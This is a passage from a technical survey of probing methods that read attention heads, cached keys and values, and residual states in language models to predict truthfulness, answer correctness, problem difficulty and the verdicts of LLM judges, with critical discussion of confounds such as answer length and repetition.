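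Long lists remain difficult to rank. In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that documents in the middle receive nearly identical scores. They trained Qwen3 models on 211 questions so that selected heads would attend more to a document than to a slightly less relevant one. The 4-billion-parameter model then averaged 46.7 on 11 collections, compared with 44.3 for contrastive heads and 44.9 for written rankings. After training, 57.4% of the relevant documents from the middle of the list reached the top quarter, compared with 14.2% of the irrelevant ones. Because the training changes the model, this result is better evidence of how well attention can learn to rank than of what the original queries and keys contained.

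## Predicting truth, correctness and difficulty from values, head outputs and cached states

The QK-score compares queries with keys and ignores the content that attention transfers. Researchers predicting whether a statement is true or a model's answer is correct have mostly used that content, by training probes on head outputs. Xing and colleagues instead used cached vectors directly to predict whether an answer is correct and, separately, how hard a problem is.

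### What a probe on a head output measures

Take a linear probe with direction $w$ and offset $b$. The attention weights add up to 1, so the probe's score for a head output is

$$w \cdot z_i + b = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(w \cdot v_j + b).$$

The right-hand side is the attention-weighted average of the scores that the same probe would give to the individual values. Anyone who has trained a probe on head outputs can therefore trace its score back to the tokens that contributed most.

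A probe on a head's output can be accurate even if no value encodes whether an answer is right. Suppose a prompt gives a passage and then an answer. At the end of the answer, a head attends to the passage if the answer agrees with it, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The passage and the marker both come before the answer, so their values are the same whichever answer follows. A probe could still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly by recognising which values reached the output, but all the evidence of correctness would be in the attention weights.

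Much of the later work on head outputs follows *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). The method needs an open model and a set of questions with answers labelled true or false. Using LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, the researchers trained one probe per head and picked out the heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. While the model generated text, they then moved the outputs of those heads in the direction associated with true statements. In its simplest form, the change is

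$$z_i \rightarrow z_i + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. This has the same effect as adding $\alpha u$ to every value the head reads.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tried the intervention again on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-5.1 rate the answers. Both scores rose slightly, truthfulness from 56.4% to 57.6% and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%.

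### Truthful heads in related models

Choi and colleagues mainly asked whether the same heads stay informative when developers turn one model into another. They gave each head a Truth Score, the accuracy of a linear probe at the last token of an answer, averaged over five splits of the data. Each input contained context, a question, and either a correct answer or an invented one. The models included Vicuna 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, and versions of each trained further to handle images.

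| Models compared | Correlation between Truth Scores |
|---|---|
| Base model and its image-reading descendants, comparable data | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna 7B and its descendants, different datasets | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna 7B and the unrelated Mistral 7B | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Mistral may still have informative heads despite the low correlation, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their matrices leaves the model unchanged. There is no reason to expect head 5 of a layer in Vicuna to correspond to head 5 in Mistral. The numbering stays consistent within a family because further training barely changes the weights. The average difference between the attention weights of Vicuna and its descendants was about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

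Choi and colleagues also rotated Vicuna's probes to align them with Mistral's, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. They take this as a sign that the two families share some information in different coordinates. But they fitted the rotation to Mistral's trained probes, so some of the increase may come from the fitting.

The evidence that these heads have a special role is weaker. In LLaVA-1.5, a descendant of Vicuna, 80% of the top 20 heads are in layers 10 to 31, but those layers make up 69% of the network. Attention maps for the top three heads highlight the object that a question asks about, while those for the bottom three show stripes that hardly change with the question. Since the bottom heads are mostly in the earliest layers, this difference could be due to layer depth rather than truthfulness.

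It is also unclear which vectors the scores describe. According to an appendix, the researchers split the attention block's output into head-sized pieces *after* multiplication by $W_O$. Every number in that output is a sum of contributions from all heads, so no piece belongs to a particular head. If the appendix is right, the Truth Scores measure blocks of output coordinates. The inheritance within families would still be real, but it would concern those coordinates, and the attention maps would have no particular connection to the scores.

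The researchers then used the scores to strengthen some pieces and weaken others by multiplying each by $1 + \lambda S$, where $S$ is the normalised Truth Score and $\lambda$ a constant. On HaluEval, where the model has to judge whether an answer is right, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 48.5% with scores from its base model, Llama 2 7B, but fell slightly, to 38.5%, with its own scores. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 27.7% to 35.0%. All these figures are below the 50% or so expected from random guessing, so the gains are hard to interpret as improved judgement. In tests of whether an object is in a picture, scores from the base model changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.2 points in four models. Random multipliers lowered accuracy in the two models where the researchers tried them.

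### Almost any head will do

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, read genuine head outputs, before $W_O$, at the last token of the prompt. In every layer they trained a probe on each head and kept the one that did best on the training data. With $L_l$ as the chosen probe's score in layer $l$ (averaged over three resamplings of the training data), the final score is a plain average over the $m$ layers:

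$$\bar L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l.$$

The results below are AUROCs, given as percentages. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is equivalent to guessing and below 50 the ranking is reversed. Each range covers six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the comparison column gives results for a probe in the style of *Inference-Time Intervention*.

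| Dataset | What the score predicts | Earlier style of probe | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueFalse | Truth of a statement in the prompt | 94.6–98.1 | 95.3–98.5 |
| HELM | The same | 80.4–87.2 | 87.7–89.5 |
| HaluEval2 | The same | 79.1–83.0 | 80.7–84.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Whether the model's answer will contain an error | 63.4–74.6 | 71.2–81.0 |

In the TruthfulQA test, the probe predicts from the question whether the model will answer correctly, before the model generates an answer. These predictions are unsurprisingly less accurate than scores for finished statements. Length can't explain the results on the other three datasets, because a classifier given only the length of a statement scored at most 55.5.

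The choice of head made little difference to the probe. When Guo and colleagues picked one head per layer at random, the score fell by at most 0.7 points in nine combinations of model and dataset. Even the worst head in each layer did well. On TrueFalse, the worst heads of Llama 2 7B reached 91.7, compared with 95.4 for the best. The heads in a layer mostly produce the same classifications, and by one statistical measure the 28 to 32 heads are equivalent to only about four to six independent predictors. These results are easier to explain if information about truth is widely available by the end of a statement and most heads pick up some of it than if only a few heads specialise in truth.

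Combining layers helped more. The average over all layers beat the best single layer in all 18 tests on statements, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed the result by at most 0.72 points in either direction, and the learned weights did worse than the plain average when there was little training data.

Guo and colleagues also compared head outputs with residual states using the same tokens, data and averaging, which most of this literature does not do. In five models, the two differed by at most 0.5 points on TrueFalse and HaluEval2, and residual states were 1.8 to 2.3 points better on HELM. Head outputs are convenient to read and much smaller, but they offered no advantage in accuracy on these tasks.

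### Correctness from the path of the values

Xing and colleagues wanted to tell whether a model had solved a problem correctly without training a probe at all. They adapted an existing method called Chain-of-Embedding, or CoE. It averages the residual states of all tokens in each layer and measures how far the average moves from one layer to the next. Their version, KV-CoE, follows the values from token to token. If $v_t^l$ joins the values of all heads for token $t$ in layer $l$, then each token gets the vector

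$$e_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} v_t^l.$$

(The formula in the paper also includes the keys, but the experiments used values only.) For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the method computes the length of the step and the angle between the two vectors:

$$\Delta r_t = \lVert e_{t+1} - e_t \rVert, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = \arccos \frac{e_{t+1} \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_{t+1} \rVert\, \lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

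There are two ways to combine them into a score for the whole text. If $\bar r$ is the average step and $\bar\theta$ the average angle over all pairs of neighbouring tokens, the scores are

$$R = \alpha \bar r + \beta \bar\theta, \qquad C = \sqrt{\bar r^2 + \bar\theta^2},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. (The paper writes $C$ with complex numbers, which comes to the same thing.) Both scores depend only on the two averages, so the order in which the steps occur makes no difference.

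For example, suppose three tokens have the vectors (3, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4). The steps between them have lengths 4 and 3, and the angles are 0.93 and 0.64 radians, so the averages are 3.5 and 0.79. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, $R$ is 4.29 and $C$ is 3.59. If all the values were ten times longer, the angles would stay the same but the average step would be 35, so the angles would hardly affect either score. Two models can compute the same outputs with values on different scales, as long as $W_O$ compensates, so KV-CoE can give them different scores. Averaging over layers adds to the problem, as it did for the pooled embeddings.

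The tests used two problem sets, MATH (competition mathematics) and TheoremQA (applying theorems). The table shows how well each score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, again as an AUROC in percent. The CoE results come from the original CoE paper, which used the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, TheoremQA | Qwen2 7B, MATH | Qwen2 7B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
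| Maximum probability | 59.16 | 45.41 | 12.40 | 4.92 |
| Entropy of predictions | 62.74 | 47.37 | 16.19 | 5.28 |
| CoE, version R (residual states) | 72.54 | 63.12 | 75.75 | 66.68 |
| CoE, version C (residual states) | 73.08 | 55.85 | 76.68 | 62.70 |
| KV-CoE, version R (values) | 64.36 | 74.74 | 76.92 | 88.87 |
| KV-CoE, version C (values) | 64.13 | 74.93 | 84.12 | 83.27 |

KV-CoE beats the residual-state method in three of the four columns but is about 9 points behind on MATH with Llama. It does better there on a second measure, the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones. This share is 63.8% for version R of KV-CoE and 75.6% for version R of CoE.

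KV-CoE's lead over the probability baselines on Qwen2 is misleading. A baseline AUROC of 12.40 becomes 87.60 when the ranking is reversed, which is better than KV-CoE's 84.12. On TheoremQA, the reversed baseline scores 95.08, against KV-CoE's 88.87. The reversed baseline would need a few labelled answers to show that the ranking should be reversed, but no keys or values.

Such a strong reversal is strange. In 95 of 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to TheoremQA problems, Qwen2 gave higher probabilities to the wrong one. The same baselines are close to guessing on Llama, so a sign error is unlikely. Perhaps many of Qwen2's wrong answers fail in some conspicuous way. For instance, they may repeat the same phrase until the model reaches its length limit, and repeated text is easy to predict. Any such pattern could also affect the average step between values, in which case KV-CoE would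 be detecting broken output instead of faulty mathematics. The published results don't rule this out.

It is also unclear whether the gains come from using values or from following tokens instead of layers, because Xing and colleagues changed both at once. In an appendix that partly separates the two, they followed the cached vectors from layer to layer in Llama, and the AUROC of version C fell from 74.93 to 48.61 on TheoremQA. On MATH it barely changed, from 64.13 to 64.09, but the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers accepted 81.2% of the wrong ones, up from 67.4%. Following tokens therefore worked better on both datasets, although the AUROC differed clearly only on TheoremQA. Following residual states from token to token would complete the comparison.

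### Difficulty from the pooled cache

The other method from Xing and colleagues, KVClassifier, predicts whether a problem is hard enough to justify long reasoning. Many current models can either answer directly or first write out a chain of reasoning, which often uses several times as many tokens. KVClassifier joins the keys and values of all heads, sums them over the last tokens of the text and averages over a few layers. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns the result into a difficulty score between 0 and 100.

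To get training labels, the researchers had the model attempt 7,500 problems both ways.

| Label | Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct answer correct, under 128 tokens | 286 |
| 25 | Direct answer correct, but longer | 3,467 |
| 75 | Only the answer with reasoning correct | 860 |
| 100 | Both wrong | 2,887 |

Difficulty here is a forecast of the model's own performance, so a better model would produce different labels for the same problems. The scale also has a weakness for its intended use, deciding when to turn on reasoning. Reasoning corrected a wrong answer only for the 860 problems labeled 75. A rule that turns on reasoning above some threshold will also turn it on for problems labeled 100, which are more than three times as common and which the model gets wrong with or without reasoning.

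In one version, the classifier decides once, before the model starts to answer. In the other, it checks again during generation and can start or stop the reasoning by inserting a special marker. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets, for Qwen3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 harder problems.

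| Model and test | Never reasoning | Always reasoning | One decision | Repeated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 90.4% (211) | 93.3% (1,632) | 91.4% (554) | 89.2% (273) |
| Qwen3, MATH500 | 56.8% (616) | 61.0% (4,150) | 60.4% (3,963) | 57.8% (727) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 84.5% (218) | 84.7% (432) | 84.5% (218) | 83.5% (242) |
| DeepSeek, MATH500 | 53.6% (540) | 59.0% (1,839) | 57.8% (1,506) | 56.6% (657) |

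Xing and colleagues emphasise the result for Qwen3 on MATH500, where repeated decisions cut the average token count from 4,150 to 727 and lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 57.8%. Most of this saving comes from switching reasoning off, since the model scores 56.8% with 616 tokens when it never reasons. Compared with that baseline, the classifier adds 5 correct answers out of 500.

A useful classifier should at least beat turning on reasoning for a random share of the problems. With a share chosen to use 727 tokens on average, random selection would score about 56.9%, roughly one point below the classifier. The classifier's lead is larger for the DeepSeek model on MATH500, where it gets 56.6% and random selection using 657 tokens would get about 54.1%. In the other six cases, the classifier is within half a point of random selection or worse. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the single decision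 gave exactly the same results as never reasoning.

Even these modest gains may be overstated, because the paper reports the best of three settings for each case, chosen by results on the test problems. The three settings read the last 32 tokens in eight layers, 64 in four, or 128 in two. With repeated decisions on MATH500, Qwen3 scored 57.8%, 52.4% and 55.0% in these settings, and the last two did worse than never reasoning. Xing and colleagues don't report how accurately the classifier predicts the labels, which would test the cached vectors more directly than the number of tokens saved. They also don't train the same network on residual states or on a simple feature such as the length of the problem.

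### Residual-state probes on easy and hard data

Reported accuracy is often much higher for probes on residual states than for the cache methods, but it depends strongly on the data. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used a model from Google's Gemma 2 family to check text written by another model. The Gemma model read a source text followed by a short continuation, and a linear probe on its residual state at the final full stop predicted whether the source supported the last sentence. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

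The probe reached 0.97 and 0.99 on summaries of news articles. On a new set of stories called ContraTales, it reached 0.75, or 0.84 with the largest Gemma model. The last sentence of these stories contradicts something earlier, for example when a bald character goes for a haircut. Detecting the contradiction takes some reasoning, while an invented detail in a news summary often introduces new words or names. Even so, counting new words was about 15 points less accurate than the probe on the news data.

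Language models wrote all the test sentences, following different instructions for the supported and unsupported ones. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly be detecting traces of those instructions.

The probe also responds to repetition. When the researchers ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive. They then used the probe's direction to steer a small Gemma model as it wrote summaries. When they steered strongly away from hallucination, 35% of the summaries contained unsupported claims and 84% contained repeated text. When they steered equally strongly toward hallucination, 86% contained unsupported claims and under 5% contained repeated text. Text that copies what came before seldom contradicts it, so a direction that tracks repetition and doesn't represent truth can still predict quite well whether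 claims are supported.

To find out where the signal comes from, the researchers estimated how much each part of the network adds to the probe's score. For attention heads, the estimates fluctuated around zero, and the most important heads differed between datasets. For a probe in layer 10, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 consistently raised the score and the one in layer 9 lowered it, on both kinds of news and on the stories. Like the results with random heads, these estimates are evidence against the idea that a small, fixed set of heads detects falsehood.

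Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found a similar decline from artificial to natural data. The study read the residual state at the last token of an answer in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. These are the AUROCs of the best probes, in percent:

| Dataset | Content | AUROC |
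|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Capitals, chemical symbols, authors, planets | 99.9–100 |
| HaluEval | Questions with a supporting passage | 99.8 |
| FEVER | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 92.7–96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 90.8–92.5 |

Each figure is the best result from about 30 layers on only 80 test items, so all of them are somewhat too high. According to the paper, the 200 true synthetic items draw on 78 facts, so many facts must appear more than once. A random split then almost certainly puts versions of the same fact in both the training and the test data, which also helps explain the perfect synthetic scores.

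On HaluEval, the problem is that right and wrong answers can be told apart without checking them against the passage. Aiersilan also measured how widely the last answer token spreads its attention in the first layer, and this measure alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 86.6 to 94.1. The study attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But first-layer queries and keys depend only on each token's identity and position, so at that depth the model can match identical or related words but can't have checked whether the passage supports the answer.

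The examples that Choi and colleagues print from the same dataset suggest an even simpler cue, punctuation. The correct answer is "Isla Fisher", while the invented one is a full sentence ending with a full stop. If this difference is common, a probe at the last token can do well by recognising the full stop, which would affect both the 99.8 for residual states and the Truth Scores from HaluEval.

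Aiersilan's probe scored 90.8–92.5 on TruthfulQA, and the head-output probe from Guo and colleagues scored 71.2–81.0. The gap is weak evidence of how residual states compare with head outputs, because the tasks differ. Aiersilan's probe classified answers from the benchmark as true or false, whereas the head-output probe predicted the quality of an answer the model had not yet written.

### Value vectors in the feed-forward blocks

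Another method uses the fixed weights that Geva and colleagues described as feed-forward memories. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, start from the output of such a block,

$$m = \sum_i k_i v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a column of a weight matrix and $k_i$ is a number that depends on the current token. Since the $v_i$ are fixed, the method, called TruthV, reads the numbers $k_i$, which the block computes from the normalised residual state after the attention block.

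For a multiple-choice question, TruthV runs the model once with each candidate answer and records every $k_i$ at the last token. With 30 labelled questions, it selects the 0.1% of feed-forward vectors whose $k_i$ is most often highest for the correct answer. Each of them then votes for the answer that gives it the highest $k_i$. (Selecting those with the lowest $k_i$ and reversing the vote works about as well.)

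Liu and colleagues compare this with NoVo, which selects attention heads instead of feed-forward vectors and votes according to the length of the head output at the last token. The third column gives the accuracy of choosing the most probable answer. All figures are averages over ten datasets.

| Model | TruthV | NoVo | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.7% |
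| Gemma 2 2B | 70.3% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 52.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.3% | 63.3% | 41.0% |

Even the length of a head output contains useful information about which answer is right. NoVo discards the vector's direction, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that head outputs are less informative than feed-forward activations. Training a probe on each with the same 30 examples would be a fairer test.

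The votes work only for comparing answers to the same question. Each question has its own typical range of $k_i$, so when all the questions in a two-choice set are pooled, the best single vector's values for right and wrong answers overlap heavily. A fixed threshold would therefore be unreliable. To judge a single answer or summary, Liu and colleagues append "Yes" and "No" in turn and compare the two runs. On HaluEval, Llama 3.2 3B reached 93.9% accuracy with this method for short answers to questions but only 59.1% for summaries, where chance is 50%.

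## Reading quality and preference from models that act as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others. This judge model either scores a text, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two answers. Researchers can compare its verdict with human raters' judgments and with what a probe reads from the judge's internal vectors.

Almost all of these studies read residual states, usually at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict, and none trains a probe on keys or values. They are still the strongest evidence that a probe can read an evaluation from a model's internal states, because they cover dozens of models and the best of them check whether the probe merely measures length. Probes on keys or values have to meet the same standard.

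### Judges that prefer the wrong answer

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked whether a judge that picks the wrong answer lacks the information needed to pick the right one, or contains that information without showing it in its output. Their main test uses the adversarial part of LLMBar, which consists of answer pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. In an invented example, a user asks for a one-sentence definition of inflation, and the better answer is a single correct sentence while the worse one is a well-formatted essay.

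The table gives average accuracy for 50 open judges, measured as agreement with the human label, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reading | Accuracy | Without surface features | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, one answer order | 0.483 | | |
| Verdict, average of both orders | 0.456 | | |
| Probe on layer-by-layer verdicts | 0.758 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Probe on residual states | 0.846 | 0.686 | 0.507 |
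| Rule: prefer the shorter answer | 0.799 | | |

Averaging over both orders cancels a judge's preference for the first or second answer. Averaging lowered accuracy here because that preference had partly hidden a preference for longer answers. The same judges have a median accuracy of 0.89 on ordinary pairs.

The first probe applies the logit lens to the residual state at each layer, which gives the verdict the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. A logistic regression then combines the verdicts from each layer. The second probe compresses the residual states to 48 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them.

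The comparison between 0.456 and 0.846 gives the probe an advantage, because the probe learned from human labels on the same benchmark and the verdicts were made without them. Always preferring the shorter answer scores 0.799, so a probe could do well just by detecting length in the residual state.

To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of each pair, including length, position and formatting. They predicted every number in the vector $h$ from these features $s$ by regression and gave the probe only the remainder,

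$$\tilde h = h - Bs,$$

where $B$ contains the fitted coefficients. Accuracy fell to 0.686, still well above the 0.507 that the same procedure reaches with shuffled labels. So a little over half of the probe's lead over guessing survives. On four benchmarks they also compared removing all nine features with removing length alone, and the results differed by at most 0.005.

Regression can leave some length information behind. Suppose one number in the state is 1 when the first answer is shorter and −1 when the second is. In four pairs, the first answer is shorter by 10, 1, −1 and −10 words. The best linear fit is 0.109 times the difference, and subtracting it leaves −0.09, 0.89, −0.89 and 0.09. In the two pairs of similar length, the remainder still shows clearly which answer is shorter. It is therefore important to also test on data balanced for length. On such a subset of LLMBar, the probe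 scored 0.684 and the averaged verdict 0.482. Regression can also remove too much, since conciseness sometimes makes a short answer better.

Human labels can also be used to retrain the judge. With 256 labels, light fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of four judges on LLMBar from 0.437 to 0.881, while the layer-by-layer probe reached 0.774. In another test, with 3,349 labels from several benchmarks, the probe scored 0.753 on a judge with 24 billion parameters. After full fine-tuning, the judge scored 0.659, down from 0.700, but Mukherjee and Sitaram used standard settings without tuning them. A probe takes much less compute to train than a judge, but these results don't show that it makes better use of the labels.

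### The surface-confound score

Probing helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. To predict where it will help, Mukherjee and Sitaram defined a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths. Computing it requires a small labelled sample but no trained probe. The table covers eight collections of answer pairs.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Layer-by-layer probe | Residual probe |
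|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
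| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

Across eight benchmarks, the surface-confound score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the layer-by-layer probe's gain over the one-order verdict. Only about 0.5% of possible orderings of the benchmarks would produce a correlation that strong. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95, although both runs used the same benchmarks.

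Mukherjee and Sitaram treat a high score as a warning that the judge's output is unreliable, but length could explain part of the correlation. Where length predicts the label, a trained probe can gain accuracy by learning length, and the correlation comes from probes that still had access to it. On RewardBench 2, removing the surface features left the probe only 0.086 above shuffled labels. If shuffled labels score about 0.5 there, as they do on LLMBar, the probe's accuracy is roughly 0.59, lower than that of the averaged verdict. This test may be too harsh, since the surface features alone predict the label there with 98% accuracy, and removing them must also remove much real information about quality. Correlating the score with gains measured after this removal would show how much of the relationship depends on length.

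On several benchmarks, most of the gain comes from asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and averaging the verdicts. Compared with this averaged verdict, the layer-by-layer probe gains 0.30 on LLMBar, 0.16 on RewardBench 2, and at most about 0.05 on four others, and it does slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. The probes also do not find a general direction for quality. A probe trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy by 0.29 when applied to RewardBench 2.

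The account also predicts no advantage from probing when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, since there is no second answer to be longer or to come first. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of human ratings in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 ratings each. Probing gave no advantage, but every method's rank correlation with the human ratings was close to zero. On Samiksha the correlations were −0.006 for the judges' stated scores and 0.017 for the probe, and on Pariksha they were 0.013 and −0.053. Because the stated scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings, the probe had plenty of room to improve on them. Its failure to do so could equally mean that the residual states contained nothing useful or that 80 ratings were too few to detect it.

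### Earlier probes of judges

In ordinary comparisons, probes had already beaten prompting in Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. After each pair of texts they add a sentence that names the winner, once as "Choice 1" and once as "Choice 2". They copy the last layer's residual state at the final token in both runs and subtract from each its average over the dataset, which removes the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2". With $\tilde\phi^+$ and $\tilde\phi^-$ for the results, the probe is

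$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\tilde\phi^+ - \tilde\phi^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. Whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their topic, cancels in the difference.

With labels, Maiya and colleagues fit $w$ by logistic regression. Without labels, they use the direction in which the differences vary most, assuming that the model's preference is the largest remaining contrast. This direction has no built-in sign, so someone still has to determine which end means "better". On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations, both versions reached an F1 score of about 0.8, and human raters agree with each other about 80% of the time. In tests on text quality and common-sense reasoning with models of 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, the version without labels beat prompting for all but the smallest model. Using 5,000 labels usually improved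 the results further.

Two other 2025 studies examined judges that score one answer at a time. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, Lai and colleagues found that combining the score estimates from all layers, without any training, agreed better with human raters than the final output did, and Girrbach and colleagues found that probes at the rating token help where the model's output probabilities are poorly calibrated. These gains seem to contradict the results on Samiksha and Pariksha. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the discrepancy to differences in tasks and methods. The near-zero correlations on their two datasets are another possible reason.

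Small models can at least partly replace large ones as judges. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the large model DeepSeek-V3 scored solutions to mathematics and science problems for qualities such as logic and fluency. Probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters predicted those scores, often from fewer than 100 examples per score level. They reached F1 scores of about 80% to 90% for separating good solutions from bad and 50% to 60% for predicting the exact score. Prompting the same small models was usually more than 20 points worse.

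These probes predict another model's opinion, which can differ from human opinion even when many models share it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges on Indian-language benchmarks. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as humans did, but they agreed with humans only 58% to 66% as much as humans agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

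### Summary quality, one criterion at a time

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used expert ratings to examine more closely what a judge's residual state contains. The ratings came from SummEval, in which three experts rated each of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The judge models were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters.

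For each criterion the researchers copied the residual state at the last token of the prompt, mainly in layer 53 of 62 (Gemma) or 64 (Qwen). They decomposed it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the state as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are thousands of fixed directions, called features, and almost all the $f_i$ are zero for any given text. Such features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers in the state.

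They kept features that respond disproportionately to good or bad summaries. If $p$ is the share of good summaries among those that activate a feature, and $\pi_0$ their share overall, the test statistic is

$$2\big(\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{\pi_0}\big).$$

A feature passes if its score exceeds 0.2 in absolute value and is statistically significant at the 5% level. Because 91% of the summaries count as good for fluency, a feature that responds to 100 summaries, 70 of them good, scores about −0.54 and so looks like a sign of poor fluency. In Gemma, 42 to 87 features passed for each criterion, compared with 2 to 5 after the researchers shuffled the ratings. The features that passed differed noticeably between criteria. In seven of eight cases, more features marked bad summaries than good ones, though for consistency and fluency that may be because good summaries are so common.

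The researchers then trained a probe that accounts for the order of the five ratings. They tested it on 320 summaries using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. The last column gives the average agreement of one expert with the other two, over all 1,600 summaries.

| Criterion | Judge | Stated score | Probe on full state | Probe on selected features | One expert |
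|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Gemma 3 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 0.590 | 0.679 | 0.683 | |
| Consistency | Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.557 | 0.749 |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.694 | |
| Fluency | Gemma 3 | −0.419 | 0.581 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| | Qwen 3.5 | −0.106 | 0.587 | 0.600 | |
| Relevance | Gemma 3 | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.538 | 0.416 |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 0.521 | 0.578 | 0.592 | |

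Probes on selected features beat the stated score in seven of eight cases, although the margins for relevance are within the statistical uncertainty. A few dozen features do about as well as the thousands of numbers in the full state, so the useful information takes up a small part of the state.

Most of the rise in α for fluency, from −0.419 to 0.558, comes from learning how the experts use the scale. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched them on only 13%, usually because it scored lower. The prompt told the judge to penalise capitalisation errors, and all the summaries are in lower case. Gemma's scores before rounding still ranked the summaries slightly better than chance. When Haldar and colleagues trained a simple model on only Gemma's output probabilities for the five ratings, α rose to 0.380, which accounts for about 0.80 of the total rise of 0.98.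 The remaining 0.18 is the evidence that the residual state contains more information about fluency than the output does.

A weakness of Haldar and colleagues' data split is that summaries from the same 16 systems and 100 articles appear in both the training and the test data. Which system wrote a summary explains up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, so a probe could score well by recognising a system's style. The researchers consider this unlikely because features chosen for one criterion predict it better than features pooled from all four. But a system can be fluent and inaccurate, so a probe that recognises systems could also give different predictions for each criterion. They also trained a probe on 13 surface statistics, which reached at most 0.138, but a system's style can surely be identified better from a residual state than from 13 statistics. Testing on systems left out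 of training would show whether the probe depends on recognising them.

Automatically generated descriptions of the 140 selected features in Gemma seldom mention quality. Thirty-six concern numbers or quantities, and 21 concern code. Since the next token should be a digit, some of the number features may simply reflect the rating the judge is about to give.

### Where in a judge the verdict forms

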